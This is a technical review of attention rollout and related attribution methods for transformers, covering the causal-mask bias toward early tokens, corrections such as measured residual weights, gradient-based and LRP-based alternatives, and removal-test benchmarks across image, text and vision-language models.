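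Dong and colleagues trained small six-layer transformers to memorize random labels, sort letters and find the outer points of a set. They then ran only a random sample of paths with a given number of attention steps. Paths with one step reached accuracies above 0.8, 0.6 and 0.65 on the three tasks, while long paths did little better than guessing. Since the original rollout gives most of its weight to long paths, these results are another argument for a larger residual weight. However, the models were small and the tasks artificial, and a path may contribute something in combination with others that it does not show alone.

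### The first token under a causal mask

Under a causal mask, the first position can attend only to itself, so its row is (1, 0, 0, …) in every layer and therefore in every product. Any score that reaches the first token stays there, while every other position keeps passing some of its score to earlier ones.

Three tokens are enough to see this. Let attention be even, so that the second position gives half of its attention to each of the first two tokens and the third gives a third to each of the three. With a residual weight of 0.5, the rows of Â are (1, 0, 0), (1/4, 3/4, 0) and (1/6, 1/6, 2/3). The third position's share for its own token after L layers is (2/3)^L, its share for the second token is 2[(3/4)^L − (2/3)^L], and the rest goes to the first:

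| Layers | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.667 |
| 3 | 0.453 | 0.251 | 0.296 |
| 6 | 0.732 | 0.180 | 0.088 |
| 12 | 0.944 | 0.048 | 0.008 |

Attention is uniform here, so the whole effect comes from the mask. Concentrating attention on one token barely changes this. If the third position gives the second token 80% of its attention in every layer and splits the rest evenly, the scores after 12 layers are 0.937, 0.062 and 0.001 for the first, second and third tokens. Rollout still ranks the first token far above the second, which receives most of the third position's attention.

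Longer texts slow this down because a score takes more steps to reach the beginning. With 58 tokens, 12 layers and even attention, the last position assigns 64% to the first token and 0.03% to its own token under the original rule. A residual weight of 0.8 changes these to 16% and 7%. The Dobrushin bound is loose here. With a residual weight of 0.5, each layer's coefficient is 0.99, so the bound after 12 layers is 0.90, but the product's actual coefficient is 0.36.

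In trained models, attention sinks at the first token add to the effect. Correcting for their short value vectors reduces the sinks' contribution, but the drift caused by the causal mask remains.

### Corrections for the mask

Abnar and Zuidema expected rollout and flow to favour the initial tokens in a decoder. To correct this, they suggested normalizing by the receptive field of attention (the set of positions each position can attend to), but they gave no formula.

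Metzger and colleagues proposed a normalization for attention flow. If every permitted attention weight has the same value c, every input token should also get a score of c. They divide the flow from token m to the prediction of token n by 1 + (O − (n − m)) − m, where O is the number of tokens. But m cancels, leaving 1 + O − n, so the divisor is the same for every input token and cannot change their ranking.

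They also say the bias favors later tokens, the opposite of what Abnar and Zuidema expected, but their own test case supports Abnar and Zuidema's expectation. If all capacities equal c and there are at least two layers, token m can send its flow through each position from m to n − 1, so its maximum flow is c(n − m). The earliest tokens therefore have the largest flow, and dividing each token's flow by n − m would meet the condition.

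A similar correction for rollout would divide each token's score by the score it gets under uniform attention at the same depth and residual weight. In the example with the 80% preference, this gives ratios of 0.99, 1.29 and 0.10, which correctly ranks the second token highest. But the divisors for late tokens can be tiny. The divisor for the last of 58 tokens would be 0.0003, so a small error in the attention weights could move that token to the top of the ranking.

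Another approach is to subtract a second rollout. *Decomposed Attention Fusion in MLLMs for Training-Free Video Reasoning Segmentation* (Han, Hyun and colleagues, 2025) uses rollout to find an object in a video with language models that also process images. Irrelevant regions often dominate the resulting maps, whatever the instruction. Han and colleagues therefore run the model once with a question about the object and once with a request to describe the background, then subtract the second map from the first. They also give more weight to heads that focus strongly on some part of the image. The subtraction is meant to remove sinks, but it should also cancel much of the mask's effect, which is nearly the same for both prompts. They report better segmentation than earlier methods that need no training. This shows that the corrected maps are useful for locating objects, but not that they identify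 what the model's answer depended on.

### Is the bias in the model or in the method?

All these corrections treat the preference for early tokens as an error. Since 2025, several researchers have instead used the same matrix product to explain why language models themselves favour certain positions. Models often use information in the middle of a long text less well than information at the beginning or end, an effect researchers call "lost in the middle".

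In *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) analyzed the product without residual connections. They proved that under a causal mask, and with bounded weights, the share every position assigns to the first token approaches 1 as depth grows. A sliding window, which lets each position see only a fixed number of preceding tokens, slows this convergence, but the share still approaches 1. If all positions can see the first K tokens, the combined share of those K tokens approaches 1 instead.

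Position encodings that favour nearby tokens work against this. One, ALiBi, lowers the attention score by m for every token of distance, so in a single layer the nearest tokens get the most weight. After t layers, according to Wu and colleagues, the most heavily weighted token is about t/(e^m − 1) positions back. With m = 0.5, that is 18 tokens after 12 layers and 74 after 48.

They also tested this in attention networks trained to find an item in a list and report its label, with the relevant item equally likely at every position. In the tests, the same item appeared at two positions with different labels, and they compared accuracy when the earlier or the later label counted as correct. The networks favoured earlier positions, more so with more layers, although nothing in the training data encouraged it, so part of the bias comes from the model.

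Accuracy was worst in the middle only when the training data favoured the first and last positions. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) argues instead that a preference for both ends exists before any training, and attributes the high share of the last token to the residual connection, which the theorem of Wu and colleagues leaves out. It derives the rollout for even attention in a long text. With H layers and an attention share of α, the last token keeps (1 − α)^H, and a token at relative position x (0 for the start of the text, 1 for the end) has a density of

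Σ_r C(H, r) (1 − α)^(H−r) α^r (ln 1/x)^(r−1) / (r − 1)!

where r runs from 1 to H and counts attention steps. Every term with r above 1 grows toward the start of the text. So the lowest point of this curve is just before the last token, not in the middle, and even attention with residual connections does not by itself give a smooth U shape.

In *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) argue that the causal mask moves rollout scores toward early tokens with every layer, while a larger residual weight and position encodings that favour nearby tokens both move them toward the end of the sequence. Together, these effects can produce a broad U-shaped curve across token positions.

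The residual weights also determine when the scores collapse onto the first token. Let λ_l be attention's share in layer l, which is 1 minus the residual weight. Under assumptions similar to those of Wu and colleagues, the scores collapse as depth grows if the sum of all the λ_l is infinite, but not if it is finite. Any fixed residual weight below 1, whether 0.5 or 0.8, therefore eventually leads to collapse. The sum also determines how fast the scores collapse. If attention's share in layer l were 1/l, which is roughly the case when the residual stream grows in proportion to depth, the sum over 80 layers would be about 5, compared with 40 for a fixed share of one half.

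To test this on pretrained language models, Herasimchyk and colleagues estimated a separate residual weight for each layer from the model's own vectors. They compared the resulting average scores by position with the measured influence of each position, using gradients and blank-out. The measure was the Wasserstein distance, which is how far one would have to move the scores, on average, to turn one profile into the other. Over 30 combinations of model and dataset, the mean distance was 0.62 for the product without residual connections and 0.09 for their version. The improvement over a fixed weight of one half was also about 85%, so in these decoders the original rule does hardly better than ignoring the residual connection altogether. (For models with rotary position encodings, their matrices also include the value and output projections, so that version differs from the original rollout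 in two ways.)

The model therefore does have some bias in this direction, but most of the bias in the original rollout comes from the fixed residual weight. Dividing by the scores for even attention removes the mask's whole effect, including the part that is real in the model. Using residual weights measured in each layer removes mainly the exaggeration. However, the distance of 0.09 applies to averages over many texts, and a method can reproduce the average influence of each position without identifying which words mattered in a particular text.

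## Contributions for or against a particular output

Even with measured residual weights, rollout would have no information about the output. It multiplies attention matrices, which a classifier computes before it scores any class. The scores for "dog" and "cat" come from the same final CLS vector and differ only in the weights that the last linear map applies to it. Since rollout never uses those weights, it returns the same map for both classes. In a language model, it returns the same map for every possible next token. The map's entries are also never negative, so they don't distinguish a token that counts against an output from one that supports it.

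Suppose a photograph contains a dog and a cat on some grass, and a model has a single attention head whose output goes straight to the classifier. With A_j for the attention that CLS gives to patch j and w_c for the classifier's weights for class c, the score of the class is

y_c = Σ_j A_j (w_c · f(x_j))

Each patch then makes an exact contribution to each class:

| Patch | Attention | Contribution to "dog" | Contribution to "cat" |
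|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.5 | 2.0 | −1.0 |
| Cat | 0.4 | −1.2 | 1.6 |
| Grass | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The model predicts "dog" by a score of 1.0 to 0.8. Rollout gives the three patches weights of 0.25, 0.20 and 0.05, regardless of which class is being explained. The cat patch therefore ranks second in the explanation of "dog", even though its contribution lowers the dog score from 2.2 to 1.0.

In *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2021), Chefer, Gur and Wolf show the same problem in a real image transformer, using a photograph of a dog and a cat and another of an elephant and a zebra. For each photograph, rollout and raw attention each necessarily gave the same map for both animals. The paper's own method, which uses gradients, marked the right animal each time. *Class-Discriminative Attention Maps for Vision Transformers* (2023) makes the same criticism of attention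 maps and also uses gradients.

### Weighting attention by its gradient

In the example, the derivative of y_c with respect to A_j is w_c · f(x_j). For "dog", its values at the three patches are 4, −3 and 2. Multiplying them by the attention weights gives exactly the contributions in the table. The gradient therefore captures the class, the sign of each contribution, and the length and direction of the value vector, all of which raw attention leaves out. In a deeper network, the product only approximates the contributions because later layers respond nonlinearly. *LeGrad* (2025) accordingly treats the gradient as a first-order estimate of how a class score responds to a small change in the attention map.

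The 2021 method combines such gradients with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP starts at the output and passes a quantity called relevance backward through the network, with rules for each type of layer. Arras and colleagues describe its main principle as conservation, meaning the relevances in every layer add up to the same total. At a linear map, each input receives relevance in proportion to its value times its weight. Chefer and colleagues start with a relevance of 1 at the chosen class and keep only the non-negative products.

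Additions and matrix products needed special treatment because proportional shares soon become unmanageably large. If a residual connection adds 1,000 and −999, the output is 1, but the proportional shares are 1,000 and −999. Chefer and colleagues rescale the shares by their absolute totals, which gives about 0.5 each. The shares still sum to 1, but the input that lowered the output now has a positive share.

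When relevance reaches an attention matrix, the method multiplies it by the gradient, entry by entry. It sets negative products to zero, averages over heads and adds the identity matrix:

Ā_l = I + mean_h (∇A_l^h ⊙ R_l^h)⁺

Here R_l^h is the relevance of head h's attention weights, and ⁺ marks the positive part. The method then multiplies these matrices across layers, as rollout does, and takes the CLS row.

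Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, dropped relevance propagation and used the attention weights themselves:

Ā = mean_h (∇A^h ⊙ A^h)⁺, R ← R + ĀR

with R starting as the identity matrix. Since R + ĀR = (I + Ā)R, this is rollout's recursion with a different matrix in each layer. It needs only access to the attention matrices and their gradients, whereas LRP needs special code for every layer type. Further rules cover models in which text attends to images or a decoder attends to an encoder. Sula (2026), in *Faithful Attention Attribution in Vision Transformers*, calls the general rule, also known as TransMM, one of the strongest attribution methods for image transformers, though Sula reports better results for an extension of it.

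The rows of I + Ā don't sum to 1, so the argument about rows becoming equal does not apply. Chefer and colleagues note that the gradients typically make the accumulated entries small. The product is then close to I plus the sum of the Ā matrices, and long chains of attention contribute little to it.

The gradient in a lower layer already includes the effect of the layers above it, so multiplying by the upper layers' matrices counts some of that influence again. As a result, rescaling the class scores can change the order of the tokens. Suppose token a reaches CLS in one step with an entry of 0.02, and token b reaches it only in two steps with entries of 0.1 each, for a product of 0.01. Tripling all the class scores would leave the ranking of the classes unchanged but triple every gradient. Token a would then score 0.06 and token b 0.09, which reverses their order.

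### What the positive part discards

Setting negative values to zero prevents a path from looking like support when two of its links both lower the class score, since their product is positive. But it also removes the evidence against the class. In the example, the positive parts for "dog" are 2.0, 0 and 0.2. The cat patch no longer looks like support, but it looks less important than the grass, which affects both classes equally and so doesn't affect the choice between them. Taking the gradient of y_dog − y_cat would explain that choice, giving signed contributions of 3.0, −2.8 and 0.

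The general rule also sets negative values to zero before it averages the heads. If one head's link from a token contributes 2.0 to the class score and another head's link from the same token contributes −1.9, their average is 0.05, but the rule gives 1.0. Chefer and colleagues criticize rollout for accumulating contributions that should cancel, and their rule still does this to some extent.

In *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) removed or masked the token with the largest absolute score and checked whether the model's confidence moved in the direction that the score's sign implied. A positive score for a token whose removal raises confidence counts as a violation. They tested nine methods, including rollout and both of Chefer and colleagues' rules, on tasks from sentiment analysis to questions about images. Most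 methods had many violations, and raw attention was among the worst. Multiplying attention by its gradient greatly reduced the violations. The general rule benefits from this even though it never returns a negative score, because it uses the sign to keep opposing tokens from ranking highly. Liu and colleagues also found that measures such as comprehensiveness could not reliably detect these violations.

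### Comparisons with rollout in 2021

Chefer and colleagues tested their methods on ViT-Base, an image transformer, with the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet. They masked between 10% and 90% of the pixels, starting with either the highest-ranked or the lowest-ranked ones, and measured the area under the curve of the model's accuracy. For a separate set of 4,276 ImageNet images with hand-drawn object outlines, they measured the overlap between outline and map (intersection over union). All values are percentages:

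| Method | Highest first (lower is better) | Lowest first (higher is better) | Overlap with the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention, last layer | 23.99 | 45.55 | 46.37 |
| Grad-CAM | 34.06 | 41.52 | 40.82 |
| Standard LRP | 41.94 | 43.49 | 32.89 |
| Partial LRP | 19.64 | 50.49 | 57.94 |
| Rollout | 20.05 | 53.10 | 55.42 |
| Relevance × gradient | 17.03 | 54.16 | 61.95 |
| Attention × gradient (general rule) | 17.32 | 54.61 | not tested |

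Grad-CAM here weights the last attention map by its gradient. Partial LRP follows *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019), which propagates relevance only as far as the attention heads. Chefer and colleagues use the relevance this assigns to the last layer's attention as the map.

Rollout does fairly well when the lowest-ranked pixels are masked first, placing third, only about a point behind the newer methods. ImageNet gives each picture a single label, usually for its main object, so a map of whatever the model attended to will often cover the right part of the image. The masking results also show directly how much choosing the class adds. When Chefer and colleagues used the correct class instead of the predicted one, the areas for relevance × gradient improved from 17.03 to 16.04 and from 54.16 to 55.04. The gain is necessarily small, because the two classes are the same whenever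 the model is right. Standard LRP also starts from the chosen class, but its areas changed by at most 0.01, so starting there is not enough to make a map specific to that class.

An ablation shows that multiplying across layers matters less than which matrices are multiplied. Using only the last layer's relevance × gradient lowers the overlap from 61.95 to 59.93, which is still better than rollout over all the layers. Replacing the gradient with the attention weights lowers it to 59.88. The overlap measures plausibility rather than what the model relied on, since a model may recognize a dog from its head alone. Chefer and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear whether an explanation should cover the whole object.

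The differences were much larger in models that combine text and images. On 10,000 questions about pictures, they removed words from the input of the LXMERT model, starting with the highest-ranked. The area, where lower is better, was 39.29 for rollout and 21.61 for the general rule. For image regions, it was 57.23 for rollout and 51.10 for the general rule. Adding relevance propagation back made no consistent difference. Removing the residual term and keeping only ĀR raised the area for words to 41.72, which is worse than rollout.

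In DETR, an object detector with an encoder and a decoder, they turned each map into an outline of the detected object. Average precision was 13.1 for the general rule, 7.2 for their earlier method, 5.6 for raw attention and 0.1 for rollout. They relaxed the required overlap from 0.5 to 0.2 and left out small objects because all the methods did poorly under the usual standard. Rollout had not been defined for encoder-decoder models in 2021, so its result depends on an extension they devised for the comparison.

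### Attention-aware relevance propagation

Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, went back to relevance propagation and kept the negative values. Relevance starts as the score of the chosen class or next token, and the method distributes it all the way to the input. Linear maps use proportional shares, with a small constant ε in the denominator for stability. Activation functions pass relevance on unchanged, and so does the division by the standard deviation in a normalization layer. Where a head multiplies attention weights by value vectors, each side gets half. The half that goes to the attention weights continues through the softmax. If z_i is a score before the softmax, a_i the resulting weight and R_i the relevance of that weight, then z_i receives

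z_i (R_i − a_i Σ_k R_k)

and passes it on to the queries and keys. A token can thus receive credit for drawing a head's attention to another token, which rollout and DecompX cannot give.

An earlier variant, CP-LRP, holds the attention weights constant and sends all relevance through the value vectors. Apart from ε, these rules give the same token scores as DecompX without biases, but compute them backward from the output.

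Computing AttnLRP takes one backward pass with modified gradients. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) uses it this way to estimate which variables drive a forecast.

Achtibat and colleagues replaced tokens in order of relevance, both from most to least relevant and in reverse, and measured the area between the two curves (higher is better). For Mixtral, a language model, they instead counted how often the highest-ranked token was part of the correct answer in a passage.

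| Method | ViT, ImageNet | Llama 2, film reviews | Llama 2, next word | Mixtral, answers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.01 | −0.01 | −0.07 | 3% |
| Rollout | 1.31 | −0.64 | −3.49 | 5% |
| Attention × gradient | 2.60 | 1.61 | 9.79 | 91% |
| CP-LRP | 6.06 | 1.72 | 7.85 | 50% |
| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 2.50 | 10.93 | 96% |

On Llama 2, rollout is worse than random: the tokens it ranks lowest matter more than those it ranks highest. The causal mask may explain this, because it shifts rollout's scores toward the beginning of the text, while the next word often depends on recent ones. The baseline may also differ from the original method. Achtibat and colleagues tuned the settings of their rollout baselines, and they describe an option that sets the largest attention weights to zero, the reverse of the usual option in vit-explain. For images, most of AttnLRP's advantage comes from a noise-reducing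 rule for linear maps, which raised CP-LRP's score from 2.53 to 6.06, while the new treatment of attention added another 0.13.

### Relevance propagation against leave-one-out

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, BlackboxNLP workshop, 2025) examines whether these scores match the effect of removing a token. Its reference is leave-one-out, a version of blank-out that masks tokens and uses the predicted class's score.

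Their first objection is to the equal split at a multiplication. For example, y = x₁x₂x₃ is 24 when the inputs are 2, 3 and 4. If the network computes (x₁x₂)x₃, the product x₁x₂ and the factor x₃ get 12 each, so the three inputs end up with 6, 6 and 12. If it computes x₁(x₂x₃), they get 12, 6 and 6. Leave-one-out gives each input 24 in both cases, because setting any of them to zero makes the output zero.

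You et al. then built two small softmax-free image classifiers that computed the same function in different orders. AttnLRP's scores for the two correlated at only 0.79. The softmax in an ordinary transformer prevents this reordering, so the experiment demonstrates a flaw in the rule but doesn't show how much the flaw matters in practice.

The second objection rests on BERT models fine-tuned for sentiment. The first two columns below give the ordinary (Pearson) correlation with leave-one-out. The others give the gap between removing the lowest-ranked and the highest-ranked tokens first, where larger is better:

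| Method | Correlation, SST | Correlation, IMDB | Gap, SST | Gap, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 3.14 |
| Rollout | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.35 | 1.47 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 6.75 |

On SST, ignoring the softmax more than doubles the correlation. Most of the gain comes from the middle and later layers. You et al. suggest that the softmax rule fails when attention is nearly even, because it then spreads relevance over tokens that may not matter or misses the large effect of removing one that does. The step that lets AttnLRP credit a token for drawing attention therefore seems to make its scores less accurate by this standard.

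Leave-one-out is also an imperfect standard. On IMDB, its own ranking produces less than half the gap of either LRP method, perhaps because long reviews often repeat their verdict, so removing a single word may change little. It is also unclear which LRP method is better overall. AttnLRP did better on Llama 2 and Mixtral, but on BERT, judged by the gap, AttnLRP did better on SST and CP-LRP on IMDB. You et al. tested no larger language models. Their printed rollout formula has no identity matrix, so the low correlations they report for rollout may not apply to the original version.

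### Rollout as a description of routing

None of this is a problem for rollout if one only wants to know where a vector's contents came from. In the photograph, CLS took in information from both animals, so a map that covers both is correct. This is also the only kind of map available for an encoder that produces vectors but has no classifier yet. Rollout needs one forward pass to score every position at every depth. A gradient method needs a target and a backward pass for each output, so explaining all the ImageNet classes would take a thousand backward passes.

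This defence covers questions about which tokens a position draws on and through which intermediate positions. When a causal mask or a limited attention window makes an entry zero, rollout is even exact, because no path connects the token to that position and the token cannot have affected it. The defence does not cover why the model chose "dog" over "cat", whether the cat patch helped or hurt, or which word would have to change to get a different answer.

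Like the original rollout, GlobEnc and ALTI need no target or backward pass, but they also account for the value vectors and the actual size of the residual connection. Not needing a target or backward pass is therefore a weak reason to prefer the original rollout.

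## What happens when the tokens that rollout ranks highest are removed

People often take a rollout map to show which input tokens the model relied on. Removal tests check whether it does. Several such tests from 2024 to 2026 use rollout as most people now do, either as a ready-made heatmap for an image model or as a baseline for a newer method.

### Defects on semiconductor wafers

Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, tested rollout on maps of semiconductor wafers. Each map marks the chips that failed, and the classifier has to recognize the pattern they form, such as a ring or a scratch, or find that there is none. The model, ViT-Tiny, is an image transformer with 12 layers that they trained from scratch, and each token covers 4 by 4 pixels of a 64 by 64 image. For deletion (lower is better), they set pixels to zero, and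 insertion (higher is better) started from an all-zero image. The results for one trained model and 198 test images were:

| Ranking | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.221 | 0.689 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.492 | 0.488 |
| Random | 0.480 | 0.480 |
| RISE | 0.093 | 0.818 |

Rollout did far better than chance. Removing the 5% of pixels that it ranked highest lowered the predicted probability by 0.36 on average. It did worst on wafers with no defect pattern. Their deletion score was 0.593 over three training runs, compared with 0.07 to 0.35 for the eight defect patterns. This makes sense, because no particular pixels show that a pattern is absent.

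The advantage over Grad-CAM is less informative. In Jia and colleagues' example, the Grad-CAM map for ViT-Tiny is blank. This would happen for every image if they took the gradients at the output of the last layer, because the classifier uses only the CLS vector from that output, so the patch vectors don't affect the class score. Grad-CAM's 0.492 would then be the result for an arbitrary ranking, which is consistent with how close it is to the random result.

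RISE, which Petsiuk and colleagues published together with the deletion and insertion tests, easily beats rollout. It runs the model on the image under many random masks, 4,000 here, and averages the masks, weighting each by the model's confidence in the class. The test suits RISE particularly well because both set the covered pixels to zero. RISE also needs 4,000 forward passes per image, compared with one for rollout.

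The most useful control compares full rollout with the CLS row of the last layer's attention. Averaged over three training runs, the deletion score was 0.211 for rollout and 0.367 for the last layer. The worst run for rollout (0.223) was much better than the best run for the last layer (0.340). Jia and colleagues left the identity matrix out of the single-layer version, but adding it would only raise the score of CLS and could not change the order of the patches. The improvement therefore comes from combining the layers. Jia and colleagues did not test the first layer alone, which had done about as well as the full product in Abnar and Zuidema's verb experiment.

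### The reversal on product photographs

Jia and colleagues repeated the test on MVTec AD, a collection of photographs of 15 types of objects and materials, some with defects. This time the models had already learned from ImageNet, and Jia and colleagues fine-tuned them to tell defective items from good ones. They used 200 images of defective items and one training run. The last column gives the overlap between the map and the true outline of the defect (intersection over union):

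| Model and ranking | Deletion | Insertion | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Grad-CAM | 0.413 | 0.846 | 0.133 |
| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.509 | 0.909 | 0.102 |
| DenseNet121, Grad-CAM | 0.671 | 0.944 | 0.141 |
| ViT-Tiny, rollout | 0.770 | 0.855 | 0.244 |
| ViT-Tiny, RISE | 0.656 | 0.792 | 0.116 |
| ViT-Tiny, last-layer attention | 0.857 | not given | not given |

ResNet18 and DenseNet121 are convolutional networks, and Swin-Tiny is a transformer that merges neighbouring patches as its layers get deeper. On the wafers, these three models with Grad-CAM had deletion scores of 0.43 to 0.53, much worse than ViT-Tiny with rollout. On the photographs, all three did better than ViT-Tiny with rollout. Full rollout still beat last-layer attention, and RISE had a better deletion score than both.

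Jia and colleagues attribute the reversal mainly to pretraining. Every model learned the same simple shapes from scratch on the wafers, but each started from different pretrained features on the photographs. They suggest that models that keep a spatial map of the image at every stage are better suited to defects in texture. In their account, ViT-Tiny's attention is only partly aligned with the decision it learned in fine-tuning, so it covers the defect without ranking the decisive pixels first. The model's lower balanced accuracy (87%, against 92% to 94% for the others) may also have contributed. They acknowledge that their data cannot separate these explanations.

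Another, simpler possibility is that the deletion scores reflect the model as well as the ranking, since a model that stays confident while pixels disappear will score high for any order. In this task, an area of constant color on a product might look like a defect, which would keep the probability of "defective" high. A random deletion order for each model would help settle this, but Jia and colleagues report one only for the wafers.

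RISE's advantage over rollout on the photographs is also uncertain. Rollout has the better insertion score (0.855 against 0.792). When Jia and colleagues gave RISE finer masks, its deletion score on ViT-Tiny rose from 0.656 to 0.989 at one setting and 0.914 at another, both worse than rollout's 0.770. However, they tested these two settings on only 50 images.

### Image and text tokens in vision-language models

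*Tracing the Evidence* uses rollout as one of seven baselines for its own method, VTRACE. The main model, Qwen3-VL-8B, answers questions about images and writes out its reasoning first. The test keeps this response fixed, removes input tokens in order of rank and measures how likely the model still finds the response. It blurs image regions and replaces question tokens with padding. A likelihood of 1 corresponds to the complete input and 0 to the input with everything removed. For questions from the MMStar benchmark that the model answered correctly, the results were:

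| Method | Deletion, image | Insertion, image | Deletion, image and text | Insertion, image and text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.429 | 0.541 | 0.278 | 0.497 |
| Information flow routes | 0.399 | 0.542 | 0.225 | 0.504 |
| AttnLRP | 0.380 | 0.560 | 0.225 | 0.521 |
| FlashTrace | 0.386 | 0.556 | 0.207 | 0.552 |
| VTRACE | 0.344 | 0.603 | 0.181 | 0.581 |

The paper reports no score for a random order, but if every image region contributed a fixed amount to the likelihood, a random order would score 0.5 on both image tests. Rollout does only modestly better than that. The comparison is rough because the model's real response is not additive.

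Rollout does relatively well on insertion and poorly on deletion. When only the image is perturbed, its insertion score ranks between second and fifth of the eight methods across the six benchmarks, while its deletion score ranks sixth on every benchmark. On deletion, it beats only ReAGent, which replaces tokens with plausible alternatives and records the change in the output, and HETA, which uses second derivatives.

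This ranking also depends on the measure. A second measure, MAS, also takes into account whether the sizes of the scores match the changes in likelihood. On the same MMStar questions, rollout has a higher MAS insertion score (0.403) than information flow routes (0.390) and AttnLRP (0.389), although both do better than rollout when only the order of the scores counts.

Rollout ranks lower against other methods when text is perturbed along with the image. On five of the six benchmarks, it falls to seventh or eighth place by deletion score. The difference is larger in another model, InternVL3.5-8B. With only the image perturbed, rollout's insertion score on a benchmark of visual puzzles is 0.622, slightly ahead of VTRACE's 0.617. With both image and text perturbed on MMStar, rollout scores 0.537, compared with 0.715 for information flow routes and 0.760 for VTRACE.

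The causal mask may contribute to this, because it shifts rollout's scores toward the start of the prompt, and the image comes before the question. This explanation is uncertain, because the paper's general finding is that existing methods rank text too high relative to the image.

### Foot ulcers and the early layers of image models

*TransUNet-GradCAM* (Asare, Sagoe and colleagues, 2025) compared rollout with Grad-CAM in a model that outlines diabetic foot ulcers in photographs. The wound contained 87.1% of the Grad-CAM map's total value, compared with 10.2% of the rollout map's. Rollout was still significantly more faithful (p = 0.038, on 200 images), but the p-value is not far below the usual threshold of 0.05 and does not measure the size of the difference.

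Rollout can describe only part of this model's computation. It covers the six transformer layers in the middle of a convolutional network, but other connections carry image features around those layers. The layers' 576 tokens already contain features that the convolutions have collected from overlapping areas of the image. Asare and colleagues also found that the transformer layers made only a small, non-significant difference to how well the model outlined wounds on data like its training set. An accurate map of the layers' attention could therefore still miss most of what determines the outline.

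*SkipPLUS* (Mehri, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2024) compared many attribution methods on three image transformers, using 5,000 ImageNet images and 2,000 bone X-rays. Methods that combine layers by rollout were not competitive with the best existing methods for image models. The paper attributes this to the way rollout combines the layers.

Small numbers multiplied over many layers can become almost zero. ALTI produced nearly empty maps on ViT-Base, where it did worse than random, although it was competitive on a larger model, EVA Large. GlobEnc had the same problem on EVA Large but not on ViT-Base. In the original rollout, an entire row cannot shrink to almost zero because each row always sums to 1.

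The other problem is noise from the early layers. Mehri and colleagues ran DecompX, which carries a separate vector for each token, from different starting layers. The maps were noisy when it started near the bottom, and starting later could improve them considerably. SkipPLUS therefore runs an attribution method once from every layer in the upper half of the network and adds up the maps. With DecompX as the underlying method, SkipPLUS came first in all their tests except insertion on EVA Large, where it was close to the best.

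This is only indirect evidence about rollout, since DecompX does not multiply attention matrices. But if the attention weights in early layers are also unreliable, rollout is especially affected, because those layers largely determine its result in a deep network.

Starting halfway up also brings back the assumption that rollout was meant to replace, which is that each position's vector still represents the patch at that position. SkipPLUS may do well anyway because those vectors still contain a large share of their own patch, as the low context-mixing ratios in BERT would suggest. The wafer experiment does not contradict this result, since it compared rollout with the last layer alone, not with a sum over the upper half.

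### What removal does to the input

Removing tokens creates inputs that may be unlike any in the training data. Zero stands for the background in a wafer map, but Jia and colleagues acknowledge that zeros in the middle of a wafer still make an unnatural pattern. If the model's confidence falls, the cause may be the loss of important evidence or just the unnatural pattern.

The result can depend on what replaces the removed pixels. When Jia and colleagues blurred the pixels instead of setting them to zero, rollout's deletion score on the wafers rose from 0.221 to 0.693. ResNet18 with Grad-CAM, which had scored 0.486 with zeros, had the best blurred score of the four models, 0.559. They suggest that blurring a compact cluster of failed chips leaves part of the pattern visible, so a map that marks exactly that cluster scores worse. This is plausible, but they report no score for blurring pixels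 in random order, so it is unclear whether rollout still beats chance.

Mehri and colleagues avoid having to choose a replacement by dropping the removed patches from the sequence and keeping the correct position information for the rest. A transformer can process a shorter sequence, so there is no gray or blurred area to distort its output. But the model was trained on complete images and may respond unusually to incomplete ones.

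Insertion and deletion can also disagree because images and texts contain redundant evidence. Suppose an image has ten patches, two of them show a dog, and either one is enough for the classifier. If patches are inserted in random order, the classifier recognizes the dog as soon as the first dog patch appears, after 3.7 insertions on average. Under random deletion, it fails only when both dog patches are gone, which takes 7.3 deletions on average. A ranking that puts one dog patch first and the other last gets a perfect insertion result and the worst possible deletion result.

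Mehri and colleagues found this pattern with a random order, which did very well on insertion and poorly on deletion. They explain this by the robustness of image transformers to random omissions. Rollout's results in the vision-language test fit the pattern too. Its top-ranked regions may include enough evidence to restore much of the response, while other important regions rank too low for deletion to remove them early.

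The amount of input that remains also affects the result. In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) examined tests that keep each word with a probability equal to its attribution score and set the embeddings of the other words to zero, so a method that gives higher scores overall keeps more words. On film reviews with Llama 3.1 8B, random attribution scores kept 80 words on average and reached a sufficiency of 0.132 (higher is better in this version), while last-layer attention kept 17 words and reached 0.052. The random scores beat every established method in the comparison. Only Huang and Chan's own method, Grad-ELLM, did slightly better, keeping 62 words and reaching 0.138.

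To correct this, they raise each method's scores to a power chosen so that every method keeps the same expected share of words. For example, squaring scores of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2 lowers the expected share from 50% to 34%. They repeat the test for shares from 5% to 95%. After this correction, random scores had the lowest average sufficiency in both Llama and Mistral, but the other methods generally beat them only when more than half of the words remained. Huang and Chan cannot tell whether the models need that much context or the methods put the top words in the wrong order.

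They did not test rollout itself. The first problem does not affect tests that remove a fixed percentage of the highest-ranked tokens, because those tests already control how much remains. The second problem could still affect them, because an average over many removal levels can hide the fact that a method does no better than chance when only a few words remain.

Huang and Chan also ran a version of their test that keeps the original attention weights after words are removed. In an ordinary removal test, the remaining tokens redistribute their attention, which rollout does not model. Keeping the weights fixed would therefore be a fairer test of how well rollout describes information flow, though not of how well it predicts what happens when a user changes the text.

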